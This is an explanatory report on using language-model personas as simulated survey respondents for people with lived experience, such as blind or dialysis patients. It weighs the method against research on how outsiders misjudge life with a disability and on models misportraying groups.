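# Language-model-simulated respondents as stand-ins for people with lived experience

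## What simulated respondents are, and what they are asked to replace

Silicon sampling produces survey or preference data by prompting a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to answer in the role of many different people. Each of these roles is a simulated respondent, and the model's output is treated as that person's answer. Political scientists have used the method since about 2022, market-research firms sell it, and some health organizations have begun to try it on questions they would otherwise put to patients.

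Suppose a researcher wants to know what blind Americans think of the healthcare system, including public insurance and the drug companies. The researcher would usually find blind participants, check that the questionnaire works with a screen reader, pay people for their time and wait for their answers. With simulated respondents, the researcher instead prompts a language model to speak from the perspective of a person with impaired vision living in America and answer the question in a paragraph of four or five sentences. The text arrives within seconds. Repeating the prompt a hundred times produces a hundred paragraphs, which the researcher can code and count like survey answers without any blind person having taken part.

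The scene is invented, but Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) used its instruction and question in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray*, which compared four language models with 3,200 human participants. They put the healthcare question to groups defined by race and gender. Their simulated people with impaired vision answered questions about immigration and climate change, and the answers were often closer to other people's imitations of the group than to what its members wrote.

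### How a simulated answer arises

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers give it passages from web pages, books and forums, and adjust its internal numbers so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. (Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference matters little here.) The error on each word is usually measured by cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. A model that keeps this error low over billions of passages has learned a probability for every possible continuation. If 70 of every 100 similar passages continue with "agree" and 30 with "disagree", the model's error is lowest when it gives those words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

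A model trained only to predict text may well continue a survey question with another survey question instead of answering it. Developers therefore add post-training, a further round of training that makes the model follow instructions and answer in ways people prefer. This lets a short instruction produce a usable answer, but it can also disturb the model's probabilities. In one demonstration in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a post-trained model gave the same answer in all 200 separate calls. When asked for the whole distribution in a single call, the same model correctly gave the split as 70 to 30.

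The persona prompt tells the model whom to answer as. It may be a bare label such as "a Black woman", a profile that lists traits such as age, party and religion, or a longer text such as an interview with a real person. The prompt changes the text that the model has to continue, and therefore the probabilities of what follows, but it doesn't change the model's internal numbers.

The model then picks each word at random, weighted by its probability, and the temperature controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, a split of 0.7 and 0.3 stays the same. At 2 it becomes about 0.60 and 0.40, and at 0.5 about 0.84 and 0.16. Close to 0, the model almost always picks the more likely word.

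To get a sample, the researcher repeats the procedure for many simulated respondents. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) started with 5,441 respondents to a US election survey and recorded the distribution of eight traits, including race, age, party and church attendance. For each simulated respondent, they drew a value for every trait at random from these distributions, wrote these values up as a first-person description, and added a question about the 2020 presidential vote. The model, GPT-3.5, could reply with at most two tokens, enough for a candidate's name. After 5,441 such calls, they counted the names. Across ten runs, Joe Biden's share ranged from 56.6% to 58.0%, compared with 58.9% among the real respondents.

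There is no standard way to carry out these steps. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of the choices: the model, the temperature (or the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers), the number of demographic facts in the prompt, and how rating-scale answers are elicited. Different choices produce different simulated populations. A researcher who tries several and keeps the most plausible one has, in effect, chosen the result, and with blind respondents there may be no real data to show that the choice was wrong.

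### Where silicon sampling came from

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a language model's output mirror those in human subpopulations. The paper was published in *Political Analysis* and had circulated as a preprint since September 2022. Argyle and colleagues argued that if a model's output shifts with the kind of person the prompt describes, and shifts as real people's views do, then its "bias" is information about many groups. At the time, most researchers treated bias in language models as a single defect, a general lean toward racism or sexism.

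They proposed four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the generated answers from human ones, and they should be able to infer from an answer the kind of person the prompt described. The answer should follow naturally from that description in tone and content. The generated data as a whole should show the same patterns of association between traits, opinions and behavior as human data.

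Their method dealt with an obvious objection, that people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of the public. A model's overall output mixes two things, the mix of people behind its training text and what it produces for each kind of person. Argyle and colleagues replaced the mix with one from a real survey:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | backstory) × P(backstory)

The sum runs over backstories, which are short first-person profiles. Their frequencies come from the survey, and only the term P(answer | backstory) comes from the model. Weighting by the survey frequencies corrects the makeup of the sample but not the answers the model writes for each backstory, so the method works only if P(answer | backstory) is accurate.

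The tests used GPT-3, a model from 2020, and data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. In one study, the model and real partisans listed words to describe Democrats and Republicans. Human judges thought a person had written the list 61.2% of the time for the model's lists and 61.7% for the real ones. In another study, the model completed a sentence about the respondent's presidential vote. It gave the Republican candidate 39.1% in 2012, compared with 40.4% in the survey. For 2016, the model gave 43.2% and the survey 47.7%. For 2020, an election held after the model's training text ends, the model gave 47.2% and the survey 41.2%. The correlation between simulated and reported votes was 0.90 or higher in all three years. A third study measured how strongly pairs of survey answers were associated, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found an average difference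 of less than 0.03 between the simulated and real data.

These results were striking because nobody had trained the model for this task. But the backstories included party identification, which in the United States nearly determines how a person votes, and for strong partisans the match was almost perfect. For independents, whose profiles do not indicate how they vote, the correlation fell to 0.31 in 2012 and 0.02 in 2020. A label such as "blind" is far more like an independent's profile than a strong Republican's, because it is little help in predicting what a person thinks of Medicare. Argyle and colleagues claimed to predict only groups, not individuals.

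Later results have been mixed. In its literature review, *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a commercial success in which simulated shoppers, across 57 surveys about personal-care products, reproduced people's product rankings with about 90% of the reliability people show when repeating their own. It also cites a test on a European survey in which adding a country's name to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from roughly zero to 0.52, though results varied widely by question. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), samples from a newer model, GPT-5.4, still diverged meaningfully from the human samples with either of two sampling methods.

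### Why people use it

The most obvious reason to use simulated respondents is cost. A ten-minute survey of 1,000 people costs tens of thousands of dollars at one provider, according to *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article by the machine learning researcher Ambuj Tewari, and the price rises as fewer people agree to respond. Argyle and colleagues reported that their simulated data cost $29. At that price, a social scientist can try out question wordings or estimate how many participants a study will need before recruiting anyone. Miller (2025) lists both, among other uses, in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, an account of work at Stanford.

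In health research, the argument for simulated respondents is about access as much as money. British funders and hospitals expect researchers to consult panels of patients and members of the public, but these panels are slow to assemble and seldom representative. NHS Golden Jubilee's *AI potential to revolutionise patient involvement in research* (2025) announced a prototype that simulates such a panel. It combines census data with "specific lived experiences and health conditions" and returns comments on a research proposal in minutes rather than the weeks a human panel takes. Its creator, Andrew Steele, is a heart transplant recipient, and the hospital says the system should add to real panels, not replace them. Professional coordinators rated its feedback as comparable to a human panel's in relevance and value. Their ratings measure how useful the comments were, and finding out whether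 heart patients would have made the same comments would require asking heart patients.

CVS Health (2026), the American pharmacy and insurance company, gives similar reasons for using "agentic twins", which are simulated customers and patients. The firm Simile built them from 2.9 million answers by more than 400,000 people. CVS says the twins cut research time from weeks to hours and let it study people with chronic conditions on matters "too slow or sensitive to field directly". It has put follow-up questions to simulated patients who do not take their medication. CVS, too, says that simulations do not replace research with real people.

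The point about sensitivity has some force, because small groups get many requests to take part in research and some questions are painful to answer. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of the practice overall, accept that there may be a case for simulation where taking part would expose people to distressing material, where a study would otherwise cost too much, or where the aim is a pilot. But the groups that are hardest to recruit, for which the argument for simulation is strongest, also have the least human data to check a simulation against.

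### Lived experience, insiders and outsiders

The blind participants would have brought lived experience to the study, meaning knowledge of a condition or social position that comes from living in it. In this report, an insider is someone who has the condition or identity in question, and an outsider is someone who does not. The terms depend on the question, so a blind man is an insider on blindness but an outsider on pregnancy.

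The line between insiders and outsiders is less clear than the definition suggests. The AIDE Project's *Patient and Public Involvement Panel*, which advises researchers in Britain and Japan on AI in healthcare, draws on its members' own experience "or that of people they support". A mother who cares for a disabled son has lived experience of caring and may know a great deal about his condition, but she is an outsider to the experience of having it. Labels can also blur the line. The persona in Wang and colleagues' study was a person with impaired vision, and the prompt gave blindness, low vision and color blindness as examples. A color-blind man is an insider to that category but an outsider to blindness. A researcher who prompts for "impaired vision" and reports the answers as the views of blind people has mixed the two categories, regardless of what the model produces.

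### Four levels of agreement

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, notes a tension in ordinary polling between measuring something that exists now and forecasting something that will happen. Forecasting an election doesn't require talking to voters. Simulated answers are also forecasts, of what people would say if someone asked them. These forecasts can be right or wrong at four levels: the average answer, the spread of answers around it, the differences between subgroups, and each individual's answer.

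A model can match a group's average answer and still be wrong about the spread of answers and about every person in the group. Suppose, as an invented example, that a group of blind people rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Half of them lost their sight recently and all answer 5, while the other half have been blind for a long time and all answer 9. A model that always answers 7 matches the average exactly, but its answers do not vary at all, and it is wrong about each person by 2 points.

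| Answers | Average | Spread (standard deviation) | Long-term blind minus newly blind | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7 | 2 | +4 | – |
| Model that always gives 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model that gives 5 or 9 at random | about 7 | about 2 | about 0 | about 2 |
| Model that gives 5 to the long-term blind and 9 to the newly blind | 7 | 2 | −4 | 4 |

The model that answers at random gets the spread right but is no more accurate about individuals. It is exactly right for half of them and wrong by 4 points for the rest. The model in the last row matches both the average and the spread, but it is as wrong as possible about every person. A health service that relied on it would send its counselors to the people who needed them least. All three models would pass a check on averages, and two would still pass if the check also covered spread.

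Real results show the same pattern of success at one level and failure at another. Miller describes a study by Luke Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 simulated Americans' responses to 476 experimental treatments, such as reading a text about climate change. The predicted average effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones, as good as the forecasts of human experts. But Miller also reports that models give a narrower range of answers than people do, even when asked only to pick a number.

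Sun and colleagues' simulation closely matched the overall vote. They then tested ten questions on other topics, from gun regulation to gender roles, and measured the mismatch between real and simulated answers on a scale where 0 means the two distributions are identical. The mismatch averaged 0.25 for White respondents and 0.63 for Black respondents. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, an audit for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) found that a simulation can also exaggerate the differences between subgroups.

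CVS Health presents its twins as models of individuals, the most demanding level. A company representative told IT Brew that the simulations are 85% to 95% accurate compared with traditional research studies (*How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology*, 2026). CVS Health's venture arm is an investor in Simile. The accuracy figure means little unless we know the level at which accuracy was measured. A simulation that reproduces the average result of a past study 90% of the time may give the answer a particular patient would give far less often.

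### Four reasons to prompt with an identity

Which level matters depends on why the researcher named an identity in the prompt. Wang and colleagues distinguish four reasons, based on a survey of 15 papers and of companies that sell simulated participants.

Sometimes the answer depends wholly on the respondent's identity. Their example is the question of what it is like to be a woman in American society today. Any answer a woman gives is valid because she gives it, and the same words from someone else would not answer the question. In other cases, such as opinions on immigration or healthcare, identity is relevant but doesn't determine the answer. People outside a group have opinions on these too, but the distribution of opinions differs between groups, so pollsters take care over who is in their samples. The opening case is of this second kind, because anyone can answer "Should Medicare cover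 more?" Changing the question to "What happens when you try to use the enrollment website?" would make it the first kind, because the answer depends on using the site without sight.

A third kind of task requires a subjective judgment that identity may influence. Companies that train content filters pay people to label messages as offensive or harmless, and Black and White readers may disagree about a message in African American English. Wang and colleagues found little difference between groups on these tasks, and regard simulation as more defensible there. Finally, a researcher may only want variety. A designer looking for weak points in a new app might prompt for twenty kinds of user to get twenty kinds of complaint, without claiming that any real group would complain in those proportions. None of the four levels of agreement applies directly to this use. It may not even require identities,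 since prompts built on random personal details produced at least as much variety as demographic labels.

Replacement is most serious where the answer depends wholly on the identity, because there the person's position determines what counts as true. When Wang and colleagues wrote their paper they could not point to an exact example of anyone using simulated respondents for such questions, and added "yet". Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) comes very close to one. Aaru, a firm that simulates populations, produced the answers, and the release lists freedom from bias and from "respondent fatigue" among the advantages of its approach. Among the findings is that nearly 60% of respondents report complications in pregnancy or childbirth, their own or those of someone close to them. The respondents were, as 50+1, a site that collects polls, explained to its readers, computer programs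 supplied with demographic and other data. None of them has been pregnant or knows anyone who has. At best the 60% is an estimate of how common such experience is among people who fit the profiles. The release nonetheless goes on to single out "those with this firsthand or close experience" and to state that more than 86% of them support policy action. The news site Axios first reported the poll as the views of American adults, and had to add a correction, as Tangermann recounts in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*

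## How people without a condition misjudge life with it

For decades, since long before silicon sampling, health economists have asked members of the public, most of them in fair health, to imagine an illness or disability and judge how bad it would be. Health services use the answers to decide which treatments to pay for. Outside imagination is this kind of judgment, which an outsider forms from a description. Researchers have often compared these judgments with what insiders report about the same condition, so they know a good deal about the size and direction of the errors.

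### Putting a number on a state of health

A health state utility measures how good a state of health is, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Researchers often measure it with the time trade-off. An interviewer describes a state and offers a choice between ten years in that state, followed by death, and a shorter life of t years in full health. The interviewer varies t until the respondent finds the two lives equally good, and the utility is t divided by 10. If someone finds 5.4 healthy years as good as ten years in the described state, the state gets a utility of 0.54.

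*Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* (Stainer, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores for the mildest and worst forms of an inherited disease that makes the skin blister and tear. The mildest form averaged 0.82. The scores came from 115 members of the British public, recruited door to door, who responded to descriptions that three dermatologists and a patient representative had checked.

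Some respondents would rather die at once than live ten years in the state. For them, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten ill ones and asks how many years of full health, t, would be as good as this twenty-year life. The utility is (t − 10)/10. A respondent who answers six years gives the state a utility of −0.4, where a negative value means the state is worse than being dead.

Economists multiply utility by time to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A treatment that moved a patient from the worst form of the skin disease to the mildest for ten years would gain (0.82 − 0.54) × 10 = 2.8 QALYs, and a health service can compare that gain with the treatment's cost.

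Most evaluations rely on a standard questionnaire instead of new interviews for each disease. On the EQ-5D-5L, patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each on five levels of severity. This gives 3,125 possible health states. A value set based on other people's answers assigns a utility to each state.

*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports the current British value set, which is based on interviews with 1,200 adults representative of the UK public. Each person valued ten health states by time trade-off. The interviews covered 102 states, and a statistical model estimated the values of the rest. The worst state has a value of −0.567. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE),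 which judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service in England, has used the set since 27 August 2026.

Agencies in Australia, Canada, France and the Netherlands also recommend using values from the public. *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?* (Elliott and Tsuchiya, 2022) gives the usual justification, which is that taxpayers should have a say in how a health service spends their money. Sweden's agency for drug and dental benefits instead prefers values from "persons in the health condition in question".

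### How large the gap is

In 1978, David Sackett and George Torrance reported that dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. If we treat these ratings as utilities, keeping a patient alive on dialysis for another year gains 0.39 of a quality-adjusted year by the healthy people's estimate and 0.56 by the patients' own. A complete cure adds 0.61 for every year the patient goes on to live by the first estimate, but only 0.44 by the second. A health service that used the patients' ratings would therefore have more reason to extend their lives and less reason to pay for improving them.

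NICE's change of value set had a similar effect, even though both the old and the new values came from the public. The new set gives most people's answers a higher score. Cheng and colleagues applied it to a 2017 survey of 7,169 adults in England and got an average of 0.891, compared with 0.833 under NICE's previous method. Higher scores leave less room for a treatment to improve them. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) covers the effects on equality. Every sampled non-cancer medicine that improved quality of life without extending life became less cost-effective, including treatments for migraine and ulcerative colitis. All the sampled cancer medicines became more cost-effective. NICE accepts that the change will probably disadvantage some disabled people disproportionately.

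The gap between patients' and outsiders' ratings is often called the disability paradox, after Albrecht and Devlieger's *The disability paradox* (1999). They interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3% of those whose disabilities were moderate to serious said their quality of life was good or excellent. A good life with a serious disability is therefore common, but nearly half of this group did not report one, so outsiders would also be wrong to assume that every disabled person is content. Both the people who reported a good quality of life and those who reported a poor one explained it by whether they had found a balance between body, mind and spirit, and by their relations with the people around them.

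Medical training doesn't necessarily prevent these misjudgments. In *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, a compilation for the disability rights group Not Dead Yet, Gill (1999) cites a 1994 study in which 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians thought their own quality of life would be average or better if they had the same injury.

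All these figures come from asking patients how their lives are going. Patients might overstate their well-being to avoid seeming like complainers, or remember good moments better than bad ones. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) therefore measured mood as it happened. They gave handheld computers to 49 hemodialysis patients, whose blood a machine filtered three times a week, and to 49 healthy people of similar age, education, sex and race. For a week the device beeped at random, usually once in each 90-minute period, and the person rated their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Afterwards, both groups read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated how they would feel living it.

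| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled after the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Estimated for a typical week, after the study | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagining the described life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The healthy people expected dialysis to make them unhappy on balance, but the patients were happy on balance. The healthy group expected to be 1.05 points less happy on dialysis than in their own typical week. The measured difference between the groups was 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. With 49 pairs, Riis and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of 0.23 or more, so the patients may have been slightly less happy than the healthy group, but the difference was much smaller than the healthy group expected. The patients did not exaggerate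 their happiness either, since what they recalled matched what they had reported during the week.

Only about a third of the eligible patients took part, but they do not seem to have been unusually cheerful. Patients who declined rated their average mood at 0.74 in a short questionnaire, close to the participants' 0.70. All the participants had been on dialysis for at least three months, so the result does not cover the first weeks of treatment.

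People without a condition are often right that it makes life worse, but they misjudge how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) summarizes a 2023 review by the philosopher Avram Hiller, who found that in most studies disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than others do, and much lower with certain disabilities. He also found strong support for the claim that most disabled people lead good lives.

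### Where the gap shrinks or reverses

The size of the gap depends heavily on whether patients are valuing their own health or a written description. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) combined 30 studies that had asked both patients and other people for utilities. With the time trade-off, patients' values were 0.05 higher on average, or half a year out of ten. The difference was 0.24, almost two and a half years, in the three studies where patients valued their own health, and 0.02 in the 22 comparisons where both groups valued a written description. A patient reading a standardized description has to imagine a life much as an outsider does, even if the illness is familiar.

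In an earlier analysis, however, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006) pooled 33 articles and found no significant gap, even where patients valued their own health. Peeters suggests that they may have introduced errors by treating several results from the same people as independent. Three studies are too few to settle the size of the gap for patients' own health, but larger samples since then also point to higher ratings from patients. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, a study of chronic low back pain patients, put the difference at 0.069, more than twice the 0.03 considered clinically important in that group. Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*, call patients'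 higher ratings of their own health "a near-universal finding internationally".

Mental illness may be an exception. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* reports that people who have had mental health problems may value such states lower than the public does, because they give mental health more weight relative to physical health. That evidence comes from hypothetical states, so it doesn't show how people with depression would value their own lives. Peeters left out mental health states, so the averages above don't cover them. Patients can also give lower values than the public outside mental health. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a study of dementia, describes earlier pooled results in which patients gave hypothetical states lower time trade-off values than the public did.

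Elliott and Tsuchiya surveyed 802 members of the British public using a discrete choice experiment, in which people chose between pairs of lives that differed in health and length. People who reported severe or extreme pain gave pain about the same weight as similar people without it, and the same was true for anxiety or depression. But people with serious anxiety or depression judged pain worse than others did.

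Elliott and Tsuchiya take the last result as a sign that insiders have different preferences as well as better information, since living with depression should not teach anyone about pain. If insiders only know more, a health service can use their values as the better-informed ones. If they also want different things, using only their values puts their preferences ahead of everyone else's, which needs a separate justification. The evidence for different preferences is tentative, because the comparison did not rule out that people with serious depression were also in more pain and so may have known more about it.

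### Why outsiders get it wrong

One proposed cause is the focusing illusion. Someone who imagines going blind thinks about what they would lose, such as driving or reading print, and forgets that other parts of daily life, such as friends, music or a bad night's sleep, would affect their mood about as much as before. The idea is plausible, but Riis and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by some of the same researchers, that count against it as the main explanation.

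They found stronger evidence that people overlook adaptation. People with a new disability learn skills, change their goals, compare themselves with different people, and get used to sensations that were unpleasant at first. Outsiders tend to imagine the shock of the first days and assume it lasts for years. Most of the healthy people in the dialysis study were told to imagine that they had already been patients for at least a year, and they still predicted a negative mood.

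The patients also underestimated adaptation. They thought their average mood would be 1.16 without kidney disease, well above the 0.83 of people who actually had healthy kidneys. After years of illness, dialysis patients are somewhat unfamiliar with being healthy. These patients reported their current mood accurately but misjudged what their lives would have been like without the disease.

Adaptation also depends on more than the body. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed people for six months after a colostomy, an operation that creates an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Those with a permanent colostomy adapted, while those who could hope to have it reversed did not. A description of the bag and its daily care would be much the same for both groups, so an outsider who read it would have little reason to expect the permanent condition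 to be easier to live with.

That points to another possible cause, which is that the descriptions leave too much out. An EQ-5D-5L state may consist of five short statements, such as "I have severe pain or discomfort", with nothing about work, family or what the person can still enjoy. People with the condition fill these gaps from memory, while others rely on whatever they associate with illness. But a fuller description would not have corrected the healthy people's misjudgment in the dialysis study. The text was already a fair account of the patients' condition, since they rated the described life at 0.63, almost the same as their own typical week.

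Contact with patients may teach people some of what a description leaves out. In the studies Peeters examined that used a simple rating scale, professionals and people close to patients gave values similar to the patients' own, while the general public gave lower ones. The emergency staff in Gill's compilation were far more pessimistic, perhaps because they see people in the first hours after a spinal injury but seldom years later.

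The two groups may also use the scale differently. A patient's standards may have dropped, so that the patient calls a mood "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it "slightly pleasant". The two could then feel quite different and still report the same number. Riis and colleagues could not exclude this, but they doubted it, because in their other work the gap grew when the points on the scale were defined more clearly, and it persisted on scales that do not allow such a shift. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, are more skeptical and argue that measurement methods probably account for most of the differences in the literature. Measurement methods could explain a gap of 0.05 in utilities, but it is harder to see how they could turn a positive mood into a negative one.

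### Whether to trust the insiders

Even an honest and accurate report of contentment may be a poor guide to how well a life is going. The philosopher Jon Elster used Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, to illustrate what he called adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have. Martha Nussbaum uses the term for cases where people settle for an option that is bad for them. On this view, disabled people who say they are doing well may have lowered their expectations to fit a narrower life. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of arguments about who should value health states, records a harsher comparison with a "happy slave", whose contentment does not make slavery good. It also includes the argument that some patients may be in denial about how bad their condition is.

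The objection is strongest against using happiness as the only measure. A person can be in a good mood while lacking freedom or opportunity, and a health service has reason to care about those too. Riis and colleagues themselves say that people value meaning, achievement and identity as well as mood.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has identified a problem with dismissing people's testimony about their own condition as the product of adaptive preferences. To call a preference adaptive in the bad sense, we must already know that the person's situation is worse than the alternative. With disability, that is the point in dispute. Someone who assumes that blindness must be bad for a blind woman, and therefore dismisses her report that her life is good, is using the disputed conclusion to discard evidence against it. Barnes asks for independent evidence that the preference is distorted.

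The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people also adapt to emigration, divorce and parenthood, and few would reject a mother's account of her life because she has adjusted to having children. Treating disabled people's reports as especially unreliable is a form of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as sources of knowledge. The entry also points out that much of their testimony is not about feelings. Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralyzed, described running a therapy practice, owning a home, serving on boards and taking her blender to restaurants so that she could eat lobster with friends. An outsider can check those facts without deciding whether her reports of her feelings are reliable.

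The dialysis patients are also a poor fit for the fable, in which the fox talks himself out of wanting the grapes. The patients still thought health would make them much happier, but they no longer felt miserable without it. Their answers are good evidence of what a week on dialysis is like, though they do not establish how much a cure would be worth.

### Trying to take the insider's place

Disability awareness courses often try to correct how outsiders imagine disability by having them briefly wear a blindfold, use a wheelchair or block their ears. *Crip for a Day* (Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb, 2017) tested such exercises on students. In one experiment, 60 students each simulated dyslexia, hearing loss or impaired mobility. In another, 50 students each simulated low vision, hearing loss and dyslexia. After both experiments, the students felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless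 than before, and more vulnerable to becoming disabled themselves. They felt warmer toward disabled people, but their attitudes to interacting with them did not improve. In the second experiment, they also expressed more pity and more discomfort about such interactions.

We would expect this if people overlook how others adapt to a condition. A blindfold shows a sighted person what the first minutes of blindness are like, without the skills a blind person builds up over years. Participants may trust this vivid experience more than a written description because they have felt it themselves, even though it doesn't reflect life after adapting.

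A simpler approach is to tell people to put themselves in someone else's position, which is roughly what a persona prompt tells a model to do. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments that tested this instruction on human participants. They had to read emotions from faces, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot lies or predict a spouse's preferences. Most people the researchers asked beforehand expected the instruction to help. It did not consistently improve accuracy, and overall it made people slightly less accurate and sometimes more confident. People given the instruction relied less on their own point of view, but what they used instead was no more accurate.

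None of these tasks involved judging life with an illness or disability, so the result applies to that case only by analogy. The difficulty is similar, however, because an instruction to imagine harder adds no information about the other person. In a final experiment, Eyal and colleagues found that the instruction did not make participants' predictions more accurate, but a conversation in which they could learn the other person's views directly did.

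## When a model sounds like an outsider describing the group

Wang and colleagues tested whether language models' simulated answers resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than the group's own answers, a failure they called misportrayal. These answers may not sound wrong, since they can be fluent, sympathetic and even true. For example, a sighted person writing as a blind person may get every fact right but still write far too much about not seeing.

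### Why a label may call up outsiders' writing

One reason to expect models to misportray a group is that their training text seldom records who wrote it. A blind woman who argues about immigration on a forum usually has no reason to mention her eyesight, so nothing in her post connects it with the word "blind". The word appears instead in news reports, charity appeals, medical pages and novels, and in what blind people write about blindness. Sighted people write much of this material.

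When a persona prompt contains the label "blind", the model becomes more likely to produce text that usually appears with that word. Most of that text is about blindness, and some of it comes from outsiders. The training text may also contain plenty of blind people's opinions on immigration, but the label doesn't make the model more likely to reproduce them, because nothing identifies them as coming from blind people.

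Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have the same problem as long as developers train them on online text in the usual way. They make no such prediction for models trained on text labeled with its authors' identities. Their argument is indirect because it depends on who wrote the passages that name a group, and the study did not measure this.

### Comparing models with both kinds of people

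To test the idea, Wang and colleagues collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. The study covered 16 identities: three races, three genders, four combinations of race and gender, three generations, people with ADD or ADHD, people with impaired vision, and people with no disability. For each identity, 100 insiders answered for themselves and 100 outsiders imitated a member of the group.

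The researchers then gave four models the same questions with a persona prompt, 100 times for each identity, in July and August 2023. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose makers had removed moralizing answers from its training examples. Before comparing the answers, the researchers deleted words that named the identity, so that two answers could not match merely because both said "as a Black person".

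Two answers can be similar in many ways, so the study used six measures, based on three ways of representing an answer. The simplest counts shared words and pairs of words. "I mostly listen to the news" and "I listen to the radio news" share five of their seven different words, so on single words their distance is 1 − 5/7, or about 0.29. This misses paraphrases, so the study also used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With both methods, the researchers measured a model's average distance from all the answers in a human group and its distance from the closest one.

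The remaining two measures reduce each answer to a rating from 1 to 5. For the question about life in the group, the rating shows how hard the answer makes that life sound. For political questions, it runs from conservative to liberal. The participants rated their own answers and GPT-3.5 rated the models'. The researchers then compared the average ratings and the whole distributions.

The researchers used six measures to compare four models' answers with those of insiders and outsiders, making 24 comparisons for each question. They counted how often a model's answers were closer to the outsiders' by a statistically significant margin.

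### Where the models resembled outsiders

One question was "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?" Participants also answered two political questions. For each demographic category, such as race, gender or age, these were chosen from the topics where opinions differed most between the groups. The table lists the groups for which more than half of the comparisons favored the outsiders on at least one kind of question.

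| Simulated group | "What is it like to be ...?" (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Member of Generation Z | no majority reported | 27 |
| Woman | no majority reported | 26 |

The simulated answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations on both only for people with impaired vision and non-binary people. GPT-4's answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, included the phrase "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Another simulated answer included an apology for being unable to "read statistics", though blind people read them with screen readers and braille. Few sighted people would explain their views on visas by referring to their eyesight, and there is little reason to think that blind people would.

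The models showed no such tendency on labeling tasks. In one task, participants of different races judged whether three messages were toxic, and in another, participants of different genders rewrote gloomy posts more positively. Insiders and outsiders gave similar answers, and the models' answers changed little with the persona. This is weak evidence that the models understand the groups, because there was hardly any difference between insiders and outsiders for them to get wrong.

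The most lopsided result in the table, 23 of 24 comparisons, is for White people, even though they have written plenty of text online. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom mention being White because they regard it as the norm, so the phrase "White person" comes mostly from others. Blind and non-binary people would have the same problem for a different reason, since other people discuss them so often. Both explanations fit the argument about training text. But an argument that can explain the result both for people whose identity is rarely mentioned and for people whose identity others mention often is hard to disprove without knowing who wrote the text.

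Some of the models' apparent imitation of outsiders may instead come from a general tendency to exaggerate hardship. In the ratings, outsiders tended to make life in a racial group sound harder than insiders did, and the models made it sound harder still. GPT-4 exaggerated the difficulty more for White men and women than for Black men and women. A model that makes every named identity sound like a burden will sound more like outsiders than insiders, even if it has learned nothing from outsiders in particular.

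### How much the result can bear

All six measures use the same answers, so a count of 18 out of 24 is not 18 separate pieces of evidence. If one model's hundred answers happen to be closer to the outsiders' answers, several measures will probably show it. The agreement does show that the result doesn't depend on one way of measuring similarity.

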